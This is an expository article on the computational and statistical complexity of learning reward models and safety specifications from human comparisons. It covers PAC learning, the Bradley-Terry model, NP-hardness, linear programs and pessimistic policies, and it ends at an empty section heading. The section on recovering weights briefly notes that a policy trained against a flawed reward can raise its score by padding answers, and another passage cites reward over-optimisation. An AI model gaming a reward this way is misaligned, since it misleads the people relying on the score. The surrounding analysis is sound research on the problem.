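# The computational complexity of learning reward models and safety specifications from human feedback

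## What is learned from human feedback, and what "efficient" means

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments because nobody can write a formula in advance for a helpful answer or a safe manoeuvre. People judge examples of behaviour, and a computer fits a function to their judgments. The function may be a reward model, which gives each response or behaviour a numerical score, or a safety specification, a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour. Computational learning theory, which treats learning as a computing task, offers ways to work out how many judgments such a fit needs and how long a computer must run to find it, and a problem can be easy by one of these measures but infeasible by the other.

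### Comparisons, labels and demonstrations

A comparison records which of two responses or behaviours a person found better. A label is a person's judgement of a single behaviour, such as "safe" or "unsafe". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) classes labels as critique. In a demonstration, the person produces the desired behaviour, for instance by driving the kind of car that the system will later drive.

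Each of these types of feedback has drawbacks. Comparisons are less prone to bias and inconsistency than numerical ratings, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, but a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information. Demonstrations carry far more, but they require a competent demonstrator and generally do not identify a single reward function. People also often do not act the way they would want a machine to act.

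Developers usually fit reward models to comparisons and safety specifications to labels, though this pairing isn't required. The survey describes a system in which Cosner and colleagues (2022) fitted the main reward model to comparisons and a separate safety model to yes-or-no verdicts on single actions. Developers use reward models and safety specifications to shape a policy, which is a rule, such as a language model, that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt. They can train the policy to score highly under the reward model, or use the safety specification to block outputs that fail it. Usually, the developer alternates between refitting the reward model and retraining the policy, and people judge some of the new behaviour.

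The learner chooses from a hypothesis class, a set of reward functions or rules fixed by the developer. In one common design, which *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses as its example, the developer replaces the last layer of a pretrained language model with a linear layer that turns the model's internal summary of a response into a score. Training adjusts only this new layer, so the hypothesis class consists of the reward functions that its possible weights can produce.

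People who see the same pair twice may answer differently, and the mathematics has to allow for this. The standard device is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r is the reward function, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points about 0.95. Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula, so comparisons can reveal a reward function only up to a constant added to every score. Developers then typically use maximum-likelihood fitting, which picks the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. The model is an assumption about how people choose. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) also analyses preferences that no reward function can reproduce,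 such as those of a group in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

### Probably approximately correct learning

How much data or time a fit needs depends on what counts as success. Most of the theory uses a definition that goes back to Leslie Valiant. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), he set out to find which concepts a machine can learn in a "reasonable (polynomial) number of steps", and the framework that grew out of this paper is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

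The definition of PAC learning uses yes-or-no labels, and a reward function r can supply them by predicting "a is better" for a pair (a, b) whenever r(a) > r(b). *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) uses this conversion, with a third value for ties. Let H be a hypothesis class. An unknown member of H, the target, labels examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution D. An algorithm PAC-learns H if, for every D, every target in H and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis that mislabels a fresh example from D with probability at most ε. The definition allows an error of ε because a sample can miss rare cases, and a failure probability of δ because a sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

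The guarantee holds only for D. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) stress in *Alignment via Generalization* that a PAC guarantee concerns one fixed measure of error and one fixed distribution, and does not establish whether low error on that measure is what people wanted. The developer fits a reward model to pairs of existing responses and then trains a policy against it, and the trained policy may produce responses quite unlike the ones people compared. An error rate of 5% on the original pairs does not bound the error rate on pairs of these new responses.

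"Efficient" can refer to any of three quantities. Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples a learner needs for a given ε and δ. Query complexity is the number of questions people answer when the learner chooses the questions. Computational complexity is the number of computing steps, as a function of the size of the problem. Papers differ in how they use the first two terms. Wang and colleagues reserve "sample complexity" for interactions with the environment and count calls to human evaluators as queries, because the two can grow at very different rates.

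Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the problem's size n, 1/ε and 1/δ. For n = 1,000, n³ steps is a billion, while 2ⁿ steps is more than 10³⁰¹. The convention is crude, since n²⁰ is also polynomial and no computer will ever finish that many steps at n = 1,000. But whether an algorithm counts as efficient does not depend on which computer runs it.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) requires that the hypothesis an algorithm outputs be quick to evaluate. Otherwise, an algorithm could output the raw data as its hypothesis and postpone all the computation until someone requests a prediction. The condition also matters in practice, because a reward model has to score a great many responses during policy training.

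### Why a small sample does not give a fast algorithm

Reading an example takes at least one step, so an algorithm that runs in few steps also uses few examples. The converse is false, because an algorithm can spend a very large number of steps processing a few examples.

Suppose that H is finite and that the data are realizable, which here means that some hypothesis in H explains every label. Let the learner output any hypothesis that agrees with all m examples. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A particular bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that even one of them survives all m examples is at most |H| · exp(−εm). This is no larger than δ as soon as

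m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Servedio credits the result to Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth, who published it in 1987. The result holds for any D, and the only property of H it depends on is its size.

Suppose a reward model is a checklist of 1,000 features, each of which either counts or does not, and a response scores one point for every counting feature it has. There are then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible reward functions. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln|H| is about 693.1 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so the bound is 697.8 / 0.05, or roughly 14,000 comparisons. With 99% confidence, any checklist that agrees with all of these comparisons will correctly predict at least 95% of new ones.

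The derivation does not show how to find such a checklist. Exhaustive search would test up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰¹, one at a time. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ candidates a second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds; the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Each further feature on the list adds about 14 comparisons to the bound and doubles the search. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats sample bounds as information-theoretic targets and computational feasibility as a separate question for each function class.

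The structure of a class often permits a much faster method than exhaustive search. A textbook example is the class of parity rules, each of which picks a subset of 1,000 yes-or-no features and answers "yes" if an odd number of them are present. There are again 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, so the bound again gives 14,000 examples. But each labelled example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds a consistent rule in polynomial time. If chance flips a fixed fraction of the labels, the equations contradict one another and the method fails. Servedio gives the best known running time for that case as 2 to the power of order n/log n, where n is the number of features, and reports a common belief that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Developers would not write a safety specification as a parity rule, but the example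 shows that a little noise can turn a problem that takes an afternoon's computing into one nobody can solve, even though the hypotheses are the same.

Noise also changes the definition of success. In agnostic learning, the learner does not assume that any hypothesis fits, and it must come within ε of the error of the best hypothesis in H. Learning from human comparisons usually requires a definition like this, because people who answer as the Bradley-Terry model describes will sometimes contradict the true reward function, even if that function belongs to the class, as Wang and colleagues assume (the realizability assumption).

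The amount of extra data needed is moderate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, implies that 2(ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/ε² examples suffice if the learner outputs the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the sample. For the checklist that is about 560,000 comparisons, forty times as many as before. The main obstacle is the computation needed to find such a hypothesis. According to Servedio, polynomial-time agnostic algorithms that work for every distribution exist only for a few fairly simple classes.

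Real-valued weights make H infinite, so theorists replace ln|H| with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Even when H is finite, counting hypotheses is not much use for a big neural network. A reward model with seven billion 16-bit parameters has up to 2 to the power of 112 billion settings, so the realizable bound comes to more than 1.5 trillion comparisons. That many comparisons are enough, but no one has shown that so many are necessary.

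### Where the hardness comes from

To show that a fitting problem has no fast algorithm, theorists connect it to a problem they already believe is hard. They most often use the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP, meaning that every quickly checkable problem is also quickly solvable. Few computer scientists expect P = NP, but nobody has disproved it. An assumption like P ≠ NP is unavoidable here, because if P = NP, a computer could quickly find a consistent hypothesis for any reasonable class, and the 14,000 comparisons of the checklist would be enough.

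Learning algorithms use random samples, so many theorems rest on a slightly stronger assumption, RP ≠ NP. RP contains the problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with one-sided error. Such an algorithm always answers "no" when the true answer is "no", and answers "yes" at least half the time when the true answer is "yes". For example, the first theorem in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) assumes only P ≠ NP and therefore excludes only deterministic algorithms. The second theorem excludes randomized algorithms too, but it assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how slowly even randomized algorithms solve certain problems in NP.

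The difficulty of learning can depend on what the learner may output. A proper learner must return a member of the given class, while an improper learner may return a hypothesis of another form if it predicts well. Consider a safety specification that selects some of n warning signs and flags a behaviour when at least k of the selected signs are present. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in the 1980s that no polynomial-time algorithm properly learns rules of this form unless RP = NP. An improper learner can instead give every sign a real-valued weight and use linear programming to find a consistent rule in polynomial time. The weighted rule meets the same standard of accuracy, but it is no longer the short list of signs that someone may have wanted to read and approve.

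NP-hardness of proper learning thus doesn't rule out an efficient learner that writes its hypothesis in some other form. To rule that out, theorists have mostly used cryptography. In a public-key cryptosystem, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt many messages herself to get a large set of ciphertexts with their correct decryptions. If some algorithm could learn the decryption function from those examples, she could read other people's messages. Michael Kearns and Valiant used this argument to prove that, if certain number-theoretic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, several natural classes have no efficient learner, whatever form the hypothesis takes.

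Some learning problems are hard only when data are scarce. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) built a class in which each rule corresponds to a logical puzzle, and each informative example contains the whole puzzle and one digit of its encoded solution. A learner can determine the rule from one such example by solving the puzzle, but this may take exponential time. With a number of examples proportional to n, it doesn't need to solve the puzzle, because the labels give most of the solution. With only about log n examples, no polynomial-time learner exists, even an improper one, unless RP = NP. The class is artificial and is not evidence about comparisons of chatbot answers. But it shows that a fast algorithm can need far more labels than are necessary in principle, so collecting more labels can sometimes save computing time.

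Learning can remain computationally hard even when the learner chooses its own questions and needs very few of them. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) studies a learner that tries to find the best action by choosing actions and seeing their rewards. It constructs a class of reward functions for which two well-chosen queries identify the best action, but no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same unless RP = NP.

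### What a hardness theorem does and does not rule out

A typical hardness theorem concerns the worst case, ruling out an algorithm that succeeds on every data set, or under every distribution, that the problem allows. Blanc and colleagues observe that the reductions used in the proofs often place all the probability on a few carefully chosen inputs. The same class can be much easier to learn under other distributions. For rules written as an OR of polynomially many ANDs over n yes-or-no features, the best running time in Servedio's survey is about 2^(n^(1/3)) for arbitrary distributions and about n^(log n) when every input is equally likely. Cryptographic hardness results are harder to avoid by assuming an easier distribution, since they rest on problems believed to be hard for randomly chosen instances and not just for contrived ones.

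"No polynomial-time algorithm" also describes only how the running time grows as n increases without limit, so the theorem doesn't rule out solving the problem quickly for a particular n. With 30 features instead of 1,000, the checklist class has about a billion members, and a laptop can try them all.

The assumption behind a hardness result can also turn out to be false. In 2014 Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz derived hardness for several well-studied classes from a new conjecture about random logical constraints. Within about a year, other researchers found an efficient algorithm that refuted the conjecture. The deductions were valid, but the false premise left the results unsupported until later researchers proved much of the same hardness from weaker and better-tested assumptions.

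Hardness is a property of the general task, so these results don't show whether one fixed data set is hard. For any single set of 14,000 comparisons, there is a fast program that prints the right weights without looking at the data. A particular data set may also be easy to fit, for example because a few features settle most comparisons or because there is a wide gap between good and bad responses. A developer whose optimizer fits her comparisons in an hour therefore hasn't refuted a hardness theorem. If the optimizer fails to fit them, she can't attribute the failure to the theorem without showing that her data resemble the hard cases in the proof.

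## Fitting a linear reward from comparisons

A linear reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. If φ(x) is the vector of d feature values of a response x, and w is a vector of d weights, then the reward is r(x) = w·φ(x). The features might be a few named quantities, such as length and politeness, or the several thousand numbers in a language model's internal summary of the response. The developer fits only w. Most of the theorems about learning from comparisons assume a reward of this form.

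### Comparisons as halfspaces

Suppose a person who makes no mistakes prefers a to b. Then w·φ(a) > w·φ(b), and because the reward is linear the two sides combine into one condition:

w·(φ(a) − φ(b)) > 0.

The learner can therefore replace each pair of responses with a difference vector, z = φ(a) − φ(b), and treat the person's answer as the sign of w·z. The vectors z with w·z > 0 form a halfspace, the region on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. So learning a linear reward from comparisons is the same problem as learning a halfspace from labelled points, which researchers have studied since Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s.

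Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) use this equivalence in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* to show that, when nobody makes mistakes, the number of comparisons needed to predict new answers is at most proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Here d, the number of features, replaces ln|H| in the bound for finite classes.

When there are fewer comparisons than features, a perfect fit is weak evidence that the learned reward is correct. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, then for any set of answers, even random ones, some weight vector w reproduces them all.

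### Computing the weights

Take two features and three comparisons, with difference vectors (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (1, −1), and suppose the person preferred the first response each time. The weights have to satisfy

w₁ > 0,
−w₁ + 2w₂ > 0,
w₁ − w₂ > 0.

The vector w = (3, 2) gives 3, 1 and 1, so it fits all three comparisons. The last two inequalities require w₁ to lie between w₂ and 2w₂, which already makes w₁ positive, so the first comparison adds no information. The vectors that fit form a wedge between the directions (1, 1) and (2, 1).

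Finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities is a linear program. Solvers work with "at least" and not with "greater than", and if the constraints only required each product to be at least 0, the useless vector w = 0 would pass. Multiplying w by a positive number changes no sign, though, so the developer can ask for a product of at least 1 in every comparison and, for instance, minimise w₁ + w₂:

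w₁ ≥ 1, −w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1, w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1.

Adding the last two constraints gives w₂ ≥ 2, and then w₁ ≥ 3, so the solution is exactly (3, 2). In general the program has d unknowns and one constraint per comparison. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that an algorithm can solve any linear program in time polynomial in the length of its input. The interior-point methods now in common use have the same guarantee and are fast in practice. If the answers contradict each other, the program has no solution. The next section covers the much harder problem of finding the w that contradicts the fewest answers.

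Bradley-Terry answers do contradict each other, so for them developers use maximum likelihood instead. With a linear reward, the probability of a recorded answer with difference vector z (preferred minus rejected) becomes 1/(1 + exp(−w·z)). The negative logarithm of this is the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−w·z)), and the fit minimises its sum over all comparisons. For the three comparisons above the sum is

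ln(1 + exp(−w₁)) + ln(1 + exp(w₁ − 2w₂)) + ln(1 + exp(w₂ − w₁)).

It equals about 2.08 at w = 0 and 0.68 at w = (3, 2).

This loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downward in any direction. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives its matrix of second derivatives, which is an average of terms p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where p is the predicted probability of the answer. Each term is nonnegative in every direction and stays the same if the answer is swapped, so the loss is convex whatever people answered. Every local minimum is therefore a global one, and an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a worse point.

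Gradient descent also converges quickly. Suppose every feature vector has length at most 1 and the developer restricts w to length at most B. A standard analysis shows that the average loss after t steps is within B²/(2t) of its minimum. For B = 5, reaching an accuracy of 0.001 takes at most 12,500 steps, each of which is one pass over the data. With 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, the fit takes about 10¹³ multiplications, which a single graphics processor can do in minutes.

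The cap on the length of w matters because, if some w fits every answer, doubling it makes every answer more probable. Without the cap, the loss keeps falling as w grows and never reaches a minimum. It is 0.26 at (6, 4) and about 0.0001 at (30, 20). Contradictory answers prevent this. If the person sees the first pair again and reverses her answer, the linear program has no solution, but the logistic loss has a single minimum at about (0.56, 0.77).

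### How the error depends on the data

Zhu and colleagues assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with some true weight vector w\* within the cap. Let ŵ be the maximum-likelihood estimate from n comparisons, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the compared pairs. If those pairs leave no direction of w undetermined, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w\*)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w\*)) ≤ C · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

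where C is a constant. If some direction is undetermined, a small extra term makes the bound usable.

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward differences over the pairs that people compared. To halve this error, a developer needs four times as many comparisons. A reward with twice as many features needs about twice as many comparisons for the same error.

γ depends on the largest reward difference R that the cap allows. In the proof, it equals 1/(2 + exp(R) + exp(−R)), which is about 0.2 for R = 1 and 0.0066 for R = 5. Because the bound depends on γ squared, going from R = 1 to R = 5 multiplies the required number of comparisons by almost 900. More comparisons are needed because people choose the better of two very unequal responses nearly every time, so their choices give little information about the size of the difference. The bound assumes this worst case for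 every pair, so a real data set with many close calls should need fewer comparisons.

Dividing the error on compared pairs by the square root of Σ's smallest eigenvalue converts it into an error in w. This eigenvalue measures how much the difference vectors vary in the direction where they vary least. For the example's three comparisons it is about 0.28, so the error in w can be 1.9 times the error on the pairs. The direction of least variation is roughly (1, 0.72), close to that of (3, 2), so these pairs constrain the direction of w better than its length.

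If two groups of responses share no features and nobody compares responses across the groups, the data cannot determine the groups' relative scores. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) name two properties that govern how many comparisons a fit needs: how well the comparisons connect the responses, and the margin, which is the size of the true score differences. Better connection reduces the estimation error. A wider margin makes a given error less likely to put two responses in the wrong order, even though large reward differences, through their effect on γ, make the exact weights harder to estimate. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the same analysis of connection and margin to data in which the preferred response is the best of several samples.

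Annotators often rank K responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2022. The basic fit can be adapted to such rankings in two ways, both of which take polynomial time. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. The alternative is to fit the whole ranking jointly. Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting works, but that the joint fit has a smaller variance when there is a lot of data.

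The other variation helps when only k of the d weights matter. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Under a condition on the spread of the data, this gives a squared error on compared pairs of order k·ln(d)/n, compared with d/n for the ordinary fit. With 4,096 features of which 50 matter, k·ln(d) is about 416, a tenth of d. The penalised loss is still convex, so it can be minimised efficiently, whereas trying every set of 50 features would take an astronomical number of steps.

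### When a policy trusts the estimate

An estimate with a small average error on the compared pairs can still be unsafe to act on. Zhu and colleagues show this with a four-action problem. For w\* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9), the actions have the following features and true rewards.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

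People compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ only once. Since a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, the n − 1 comparisons give an accurate estimate of the second weight. Only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ gives information about the first weight. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person has a 27% chance of picking a₂, the worse action. If that happens, the fitted first weight is positive, and a policy that takes the action with the highest estimated reward chooses a₁ or a₂, whose true rewards are at least 1 lower than that of a₄. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss of this policy is at least 0.1 for every n greater than 1, so more comparisons of a₁ with a₂ cannot bring it below 0.1.

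Their remedy is a pessimistic learner, which collects all weight vectors that are plausible under the error bound and scores each action by the lowest reward that any of them gives it. One answer is not nearly enough to rule out the true first weight of −1, so a₁ and a₂ score no higher than their true rewards of −0.9 and −1. The score of a₃ is exactly 0. People never judged a₄, but they compared a₁ and a₂ n − 1 times, and the difference between those two actions' features equals the features of a₄, so its pessimistic score approaches 0.1 as n grows. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

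In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most the error bound multiplied by a number that measures how poorly the compared pairs determine the reward of the best policy's responses. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all problems where that number is the same. Pairs that help determine the reward of bad responses matter much less, because pessimism only has to keep those responses from being scored too high.

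When the reward model is a neural network, the set of plausible weights is usually too complicated to compute. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty in InstructGPT's training for drifting from the original model has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. They also connect their example to the finding by Gao and colleagues (2022) that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy trains against a learned reward model.

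Later work suggests that such a penalty may make explicit pessimism unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies training with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference policy. It proves that acting directly on the estimated reward then needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons, matching the guarantees that earlier work obtained with pessimism. This is consistent with the four-action example because the policy there puts all its probability on one action, whereas under the KL penalty every policy that could turn out to be optimal keeps each response's probability within a bounded factor of its reference probability.

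That factor can reach e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, when rewards span 5 points and the penalty weight is 0.1, because the optimal policy multiplies reference probabilities by exp(reward / penalty weight). The theorem therefore gives little assurance to a developer who uses a weak penalty.

### Predicting answers and recovering the weights

"Learning the reward" can mean predicting which of two new responses is truly better or finding a vector close to w\*, and Ge and colleagues treat these as separate goals. They also distinguish between a learner that receives comparisons drawn from some distribution and one that makes up its own questions. Their weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the length of w and leaves only its direction to find. "Efficient" in their results mainly means using a polynomial number of comparisons.

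| Task | No noise | Bradley-Terry noise |
|---|---|---|
| Given data, predict answers | Efficient | Not for every distribution; efficient for well-behaved ones |
| Given data, recover w\* | Impossible for some distributions | Efficient if the data vary enough in every direction |
| Chosen questions, predict answers | Efficient | Efficient if near-ties are rare |
| Chosen questions, recover w\* | Efficient | Efficient |

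The negative result about prediction comes from near-ties. If every pair in the data has a true reward difference of 0.001, a Bradley-Terry judge picks the better response with probability 0.50025, and it takes roughly 20 million answers to identify that response with 99% confidence. Ge and colleagues use even smaller differences to construct distributions for which the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially in 1/ε.

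How much this matters depends on what a developer counts as an error. Ge and colleagues count every wrongly ordered pair as a full error, however close the two rewards are, but a policy that picks the worse of two such responses loses only a thousandth of a point. Under the agnostic definition from the previous section, the problem disappears, because when answers are nearly random, every hypothesis predicts them about as well as the best one. Zhu and colleagues' error bound also holds for this data, since it measures errors in reward differences rather than in their signs.

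Prediction becomes efficient again when near-ties are rare. Ge and colleagues use the Tsybakov noise condition, which limits how often the judge's answer is close to a coin toss. They show that Bradley-Terry noise satisfies this condition if the feature vectors have few extreme values and a density that is neither too concentrated nor too thin near the centre. An existing algorithm for learning halfspaces can then predict the judge's answers in polynomial time. Nobody has shown that the features of a language model's responses are distributed this way.

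Recovering w\* can fail even without noise and with any number of comparisons. In the proof, one response in every pair is higher on all features. Since the weights are non-negative, the person always prefers that response, so the answers would be the same under every w. A learner can therefore predict the answers perfectly without getting any information about the weights.

The same thing happens in a milder form whenever features move together. If the longer answer in every compared pair is also better sourced, and the difference is the same on both features, then the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) on length and sourcing predict the same preferences. A developer who tests the reward model on more pairs of this kind will find nothing wrong with any of these weights. But a policy trained against (1, 0) can raise its score by padding its answers without adding sources, and the three weight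 vectors disagree on how to score those answers.

Noise in the judge's answers can help the learner. Suppose the difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the true weights are (0.7, 0.3). A faultless judge always prefers the first response in both cases, which shows that both weights are positive but not how large they are. A Bradley-Terry judge prefers it 67% of the time in the first case and 57% in the second, and the formula converts these frequencies back into 0.7 and 0.3. The maximum-likelihood fit therefore recovers w\* from Bradley-Terry answers as long as Σ's smallest eigenvalue is bounded away from zero. Ge and colleagues extend the result to some other noise models, if the learner knows which one applies.

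All of this information comes from the assumed link between reward differences and choice frequencies, so it is only as reliable as that assumption. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the assumption is false, the fit with unlimited data finds the reward in the class whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over pairs according to how often people compared them. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same quantity as in the KL penalty. A developer who changes the mix of pairs may therefore get different weights from the same people.

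The problem is much easier when the learner can choose which pairs to compare. In the noise-free case, Ge and colleagues run a binary search on each coordinate. The learner keeps a region that must contain w\*, constructs a pair whose difference vector is perpendicular to a plane through the middle of the region, and discards the half that the answer rules out. Getting within distance ε of w\* takes on the order of d·log(√d/ε) questions. For 1,000 features and ε = 0.01, that is somewhat over 10,000 questions, and each further decimal place takes a few thousand more. When the learner instead fits a reward to Bradley-Terry answers about pairs it did not choose, each further decimal place multiplies the number of comparisons by a hundred.

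Economists and marketing researchers have long elicited preferences in a similar way. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), a recent example, assumes that people make no errors in their answers and that the answers are recorded correctly.

If the answers are noisy, the algorithm of Ge and colleagues asks each question many times and takes the majority answer. For Bradley-Terry noise, the total number of questions remains polynomial. But the analysis treats the repeated answers as independent, and a person asked the same question fifty times will probably remember her first answer and repeat it. Asking different people avoids this problem, but they may not share the same w.

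Constructing each question also takes computation, which the number of questions doesn't measure. The learner must find two actual responses whose feature vectors differ by the chosen vector. If the features are the raw inputs or a linear function of them, linear programming finds the responses in polynomial time. If φ is a language model, the learner has to find text that the network maps to a specified point, and such text may not exist or may make no sense to the person judging it.

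### Linear programs for offline reward learning

Linear programming can also handle sequences of actions and combine comparisons with demonstrations. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that moves between finitely many states by taking actions. "Offline" means that the learner has only recorded data and cannot try out actions itself. The unknown reward r is a table with one number between −1 and 1 for each state and action.

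The total reward of a recorded sequence is the sum of the entries for the steps it contains, with later steps counting for less. This is r·ψ, where ψ lists how often each combination occurs, so a comparison of two sequences is again a linear constraint:

r·(ψ(rejected) − ψ(preferred)) ≤ ε.

The slack ε allows answers that contradict r slightly. If ε ≥ 0, the table r = 0 satisfies every constraint, as w = 0 did earlier.

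Demonstrations also give linear constraints on r, but deriving them takes more steps. If r is known, the best policy can be found by solving a linear program whose unknowns are the frequencies with which the policy visits each state and takes each action. Every linear program has a dual, and a solution is optimal exactly when some solution of the dual has the same value. Kim and colleagues fix these frequencies at those observed from the expert and treat r as the unknown, which makes the optimality conditions linear in r. The reward tables that satisfy these conditions, up to a small tolerance, are those under which the expert's behaviour is nearly optimal. To use both types of feedback, the learner looks for a table that satisfies both sets of constraints. To avoid r = 0, it can choose the one under which the expert beats a random policy by the most.

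The running time is polynomial in the number of table entries, or in the number of parameters if the developer writes the table as a linear function of a few parameters. It also depends on how the developer writes the constraints. One version in the paper has a constraint for every pattern of plus and minus signs over the states, so ten states require 1,024 constraints and a hundred require more than 10³⁰. A standard reformulation adds one variable per state and expresses the same condition for a hundred states with a few hundred constraints.

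The method assumes that the expert is close to optimal for the reward the learner is trying to recover, but it does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. The guarantee compares the expert only with policies whose visit frequency for each state-action pair is at most a fixed multiple of the expert's, so it does not cover behaviour that the expert never showed. If the developer replaces the table with a neural network, the problem is no longer a linear program.

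Kim and colleagues argue that their method is more robust than maximum likelihood. In their example, a judge who never errs prefers action a₃ to a₂ and a₂ to a₁. If people compare a₁ with a₂ more than about forty times as often as a₂ with a₃, and never compare a₁ with a₃, the logistic fit ranks a₂ above a₃. Bradley-Terry rewards would have to be infinitely large to match a judge who never errs. The cap rules this out, so the best fit uses most of the permitted length to separate a₁ from a₂, the pair compared most often. The pessimistic policy also fails, because it penalises a₃ for appearing in so few comparisons. The linear program needs only one comparison of a₂ with a₃, included as a constraint with a margin, to get the right answer.

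The linear program loses this advantage when the judge is noisy. If people compare the same two sequences often enough, some will prefer one and some the other. The two resulting constraints force the rewards to within ε of each other, even if 90% of the answers agreed. A larger ε avoids this but weakens every constraint, including those from unanimous answers. The experiments that compare the two methods on human feedback used simulated judges that always chose the sequence with the higher reward, which favours the linear program.

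The theorem about new comparisons also needs a caveat, because its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if r were fixed before the data were collected, when the program chooses r to fit that data. For N comparisons, the theorem bounds the chance that a new answer violates the fitted reward's constraint by √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), regardless of the table's size. This is about 5% for N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. But a table with more than 1,000 entries can typically fit 1,000 comparisons answered by coin toss, and it will still be wrong about half of the next 1,000. A bound that holds for the fitted reward has to grow with the number of parameters, as the halfspace bound does.

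## How mislabelled comparisons make linear fitting hard

The three comparisons in the two-feature example left a wedge of weight vectors that fit them all. Suppose the person now judges a fourth pair, with difference vector (0, −1), and again prefers the first response. This answer requires −w₂ > 0, so w₂ must be negative. But the second and third comparisons require −w₁ + 2w₂ > 0 and w₁ − w₂ > 0, and adding these inequalities gives w₂ > 0. No w fits all four answers, so the learner has to treat at least one of them as a mistake.

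The vector w = (3, 2) fits every answer except the fourth, and w = (1, −1) fits every answer except the second, so either answer could be the mistake. We therefore can't tell from these four answers whether the second feature makes a response better (weight 2) or worse (weight −1).

With more data, the obvious rule is to choose the w that violates the fewest answers. For two features this is easy. Each comparison defines a line w·z = 0 through the origin, and all weight vectors on the same side of every line violate the same answers. Four lines cut the plane into eight wedges, so the learner can test one w from each. In general, n comparisons with d features allow at most

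2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

patterns of satisfied and violated answers, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. For n = 4 and d = 2 this gives 8. For n = 100 and d = 20 it gives about 2.8 × 10²⁰, and a computer that tested a billion patterns a second would need almost 9,000 years.

For a fixed number of features d, the number of answer patterns a linear reward can produce on n comparisons grows only as nᵈ⁻¹. Exhaustive search can therefore work for a reward with three or four named features, but not for one with the thousands of features in a language model's internal representation. The large number of patterns doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because there are just as many when the answers contain no errors, and linear programming then finds the right one quickly.

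### Fewest violations and agnostic learning

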